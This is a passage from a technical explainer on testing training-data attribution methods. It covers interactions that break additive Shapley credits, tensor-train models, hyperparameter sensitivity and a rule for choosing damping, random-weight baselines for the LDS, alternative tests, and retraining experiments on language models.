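Step 3 adds up individual credits, which assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails even though every credit is correct. The training data has four groups, and the network succeeds (outputs 1) only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of ¼.

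| Training data | Actual output | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One group from each pair | 1 | 0.5 |
| Groups 1 and 2 only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Groups 3 and 4 only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any three groups | 1 | 0.75 |
| All four groups | 1 | 1 |

If each subset in the test contains two groups, the sums are all equal, so the LDS is undefined. A network whose output rose by ¼ with each added group would have the same Shapley values, but it would output 0.5 for every pair of groups.

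To study such effects, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to apply three arithmetic operations in a row. The training data had 24 removable groups. For each type of question, three interchangeable groups taught one of the necessary operations and three others taught another. They retrained on 1,024 of the roughly 17 million possible subsets of groups and fitted several models to the outcomes. One was a *tensor train*, which represents the outcomes for all subsets as a product of small matrices, one per group, so it can describe interactions among many groups with few numbers.

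| Model of the outcomes | Error on new subsets | Error when removing all sources of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual credits only | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Individual groups and pairs | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.395 |

Always predicting the average would score about 1 in the middle column. The last column gives the typical error in the log-probability of the correct answer.

In an experiment with eight groups, adding up individual credits lost information about the retraining outcomes. The tensor train's own predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.697 with those outcomes. Sums of Shapley values computed from the same tensor train had an average correlation of 0.358, about the same as a simple linear model (0.341).

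Joint effects can also change during training. In another experiment, the researchers divided the longest arithmetic expressions in the training data into two equal groups. Around the time the network learned to solve such expressions, each group made the other more useful. By the end of training, either group could largely replace the other.

Heidari and colleagues designed the operations task to have strong interactions, and the tensor models' advantage was less consistent on other tasks. In a news classification task, simpler models estimated the credits better when the researchers compared results across all sample sizes. Better forecasts also didn't guarantee better choices of data. With 1,024 observed subsets of the 24 groups, the tensor train's top choice of three groups covered every necessary operation for eight of ten question types, while a cubic polynomial's top choice did so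 for all ten.

### How settings change the score

How well an attribution method does depends partly on its settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of six methods and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models per task. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

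The best settings differed between tasks. Gradients from the fifth pass through the training data worked best for handwritten digits but poorly for pictures of cats and dogs. Later checkpoints sometimes gave worse scores than earlier ones, which is surprising because influence functions assume that training has converged.

The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Earlier work found that TRAK could perform worse when it compressed gradients less, even though less compression preserves more information. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient damping. With a suitable amount of damping, the less compressed gradients scored better.

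The choice of layers also matters. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion and computed the LDS separately for 128 groups of parameters. Some groups scored much higher than others, and the groups that best identified the training images behind a picture's style differed from those that worked best for its background.

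Trying out settings on the LDS itself requires many retrained networks, so Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping δ without retraining. Let g be the gradient of the output for a new input and C a curvature matrix built from the training gradients. They compute

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where t_k = gᵀ(C + δI)⁻ᵏCg

and choose the δ for which the average ξ over a set of inputs is closest to 0.5. As δ grows, differences in curvature matter less and ξ approaches 1. For example, suppose there are two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the squared gradients along them are also 1 and 0.01. Then ξ is 0.20 without damping, 0.50 with δ = 0.02 and 0.96 with δ = 0.1, so the rule selects 0.02.

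The rule generally gave a good value, often close to the best, in tests on six combinations of data, model and compression. The researchers derived ξ from a condition under which more damping improves the score, but they chose the target of 0.5 empirically. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

An analyst who tunes settings on retrained networks should hold out some subsets for the final test. Otherwise, the reported score will be too high, because the analyst will have chosen settings that happen to suit the subsets used in the test.

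### What scores from untrained networks imply

Zhang and colleagues computed attributions from networks with random weights and compared them with the outputs of trained networks. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero for all three models: logistic regression, a three-layer network and a ResNet-9. The score rose when they averaged over more random networks. Influence functions and TracIn also scored above zero but lower than TRAK, and the representer method was close to chance.

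The result was similar for GPT-2 and Wikipedia text. TRAK scored 0.1821 with gradients from the pretrained model, before it was trained on any of the examples in question, and 0.1613 with gradients from the fine-tuned model. This shows that an attribution can reach its usual score without any information about what the model learned from those examples. The difference between the scores is small and comes from a single comparison, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes attributions worse.

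One likely explanation is that similar inputs with the same label tend to have similar gradients even in a random network, and training on similar examples tends to help. The architecture affects which inputs count as similar. Zhang and colleagues used gradients from different models to forecast the outputs of retrained ResNet-9s. Forecasts using another ResNet-9 scored 0.32, those using a tiny ResNet with 1.5% as many parameters scored 0.21, and those using logistic regression scored 0.05.

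These scores successfully forecast the effects of data, and may be good enough for choosing what to train on. Zhang and colleagues kept the 60% of training examples with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. Scores from the pretrained model and scores from the fine-tuned model led to similar results, and both beat random selection.

An LDS above zero is not enough to show that an attribution reflects what a network learned in training. The score is evidence of this only if it is higher than the LDS obtained by repeating the attribution with random weights or, for a fine-tuned model, with the pretrained weights.

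### Other tests

Analysts can also check credits by removing one example, by removing the highest-ranked examples together, or by looking for wrong labels.

| Test | What it checks | Retraining required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The effect of a single example | Many seeds for every example tested | Noise usually hides the effect |
| Removing top-ranked examples | Whether they matter as a group | New networks for every input and group size | Doesn't test how the group shares credit |
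| Finding wrong labels | Whether the scores expose known errors | None on subsets | Doesn't test credit for a particular prediction |

*Leave-one-out retraining* is the most direct test, but noise makes it impractical for most examples. In the earlier case of 50,000 examples with equal effects, choosing a random half produces a variance of 12,500 times the square of one example's effect. With λ = 3.43, the standard deviation of the noise is about 207 times that effect. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 343,000 networks trained with the example and as many without it. For an exceptional example with 100 times the usual effect, about 34 of each would be enough.

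Retraining with more seeds doesn't help when training data is redundant, because leave-one-out effects are then close to zero. In one of Heidari and colleagues' tasks, the effect was exactly zero for every group.

*Removing top-ranked examples* produces larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from noise. In the *brittleness test*, an analyst removes the examples with the most credit for a prediction and retrains the network, removing more each time until the prediction changes. The fewer examples this takes, the better the ranking. The test can detect the joint importance of duplicates if the attribution ranks all of them highly. For comparison, the analyst should also retrain after removing the same number of random examples of the same class, since losing many images of antelopes will make any network worse at recognizing them.

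*Finding wrong labels*, the test that Yeh and colleagues used, takes the least computation. But it requires only one number per training example, so a method can pass without identifying which predictions each example affects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRAK, influence functions and TracIn did better than chance at this task even with random weights.

An analyst who needs to defend the credit assigned for one prediction should start with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for that input, then remove the top-ranked group of training examples and retrain with several seeds. Leave-one-out retraining is worth doing only for a few examples with unusually large credit.

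### Retraining language models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Vary and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on random halves of 4,656 pieces of text. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, had an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds. At the median noise level, correcting for retraining noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the gap to a perfect score of 1 has other causes.

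The largest language model in these experiments is Qwen2-7B, with about 7 billion parameters. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights 96 times, each time on a subset of ten small groups of documents about people's sports and music. Individual credits explained 58% of the variance in held-out outcomes, compared with 67% for a single tensor model and 73% for an average of several tensor models.

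The experiment had only four documents per group, so it tested credit for groups in a very small dataset. The researchers repeated the retraining with other seeds for only four of the 88 subsets, which is too few to measure the retraining noise well. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise.

All these language experiments except the arithmetic ones involved fine-tuning an existing model. The results therefore concern credit for fine-tuning data and don't show whether attributions to the much larger pretraining corpus are correct.

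Researchers can save computation by calculating credits with a small model and testing them on a larger one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRAK forecast GPT-2's outputs about as well with gradients from DistilGPT2, which is a third smaller, as with GPT-2's own gradients (0.165 compared with 0.169). With a model of only 3.7 million parameters, the score fell to 0.104. They also cite a study in which 125-million-parameter models helped select training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This supports using small models to choose data, but choosing useful data is much easier than dividing credit for a single prediction.
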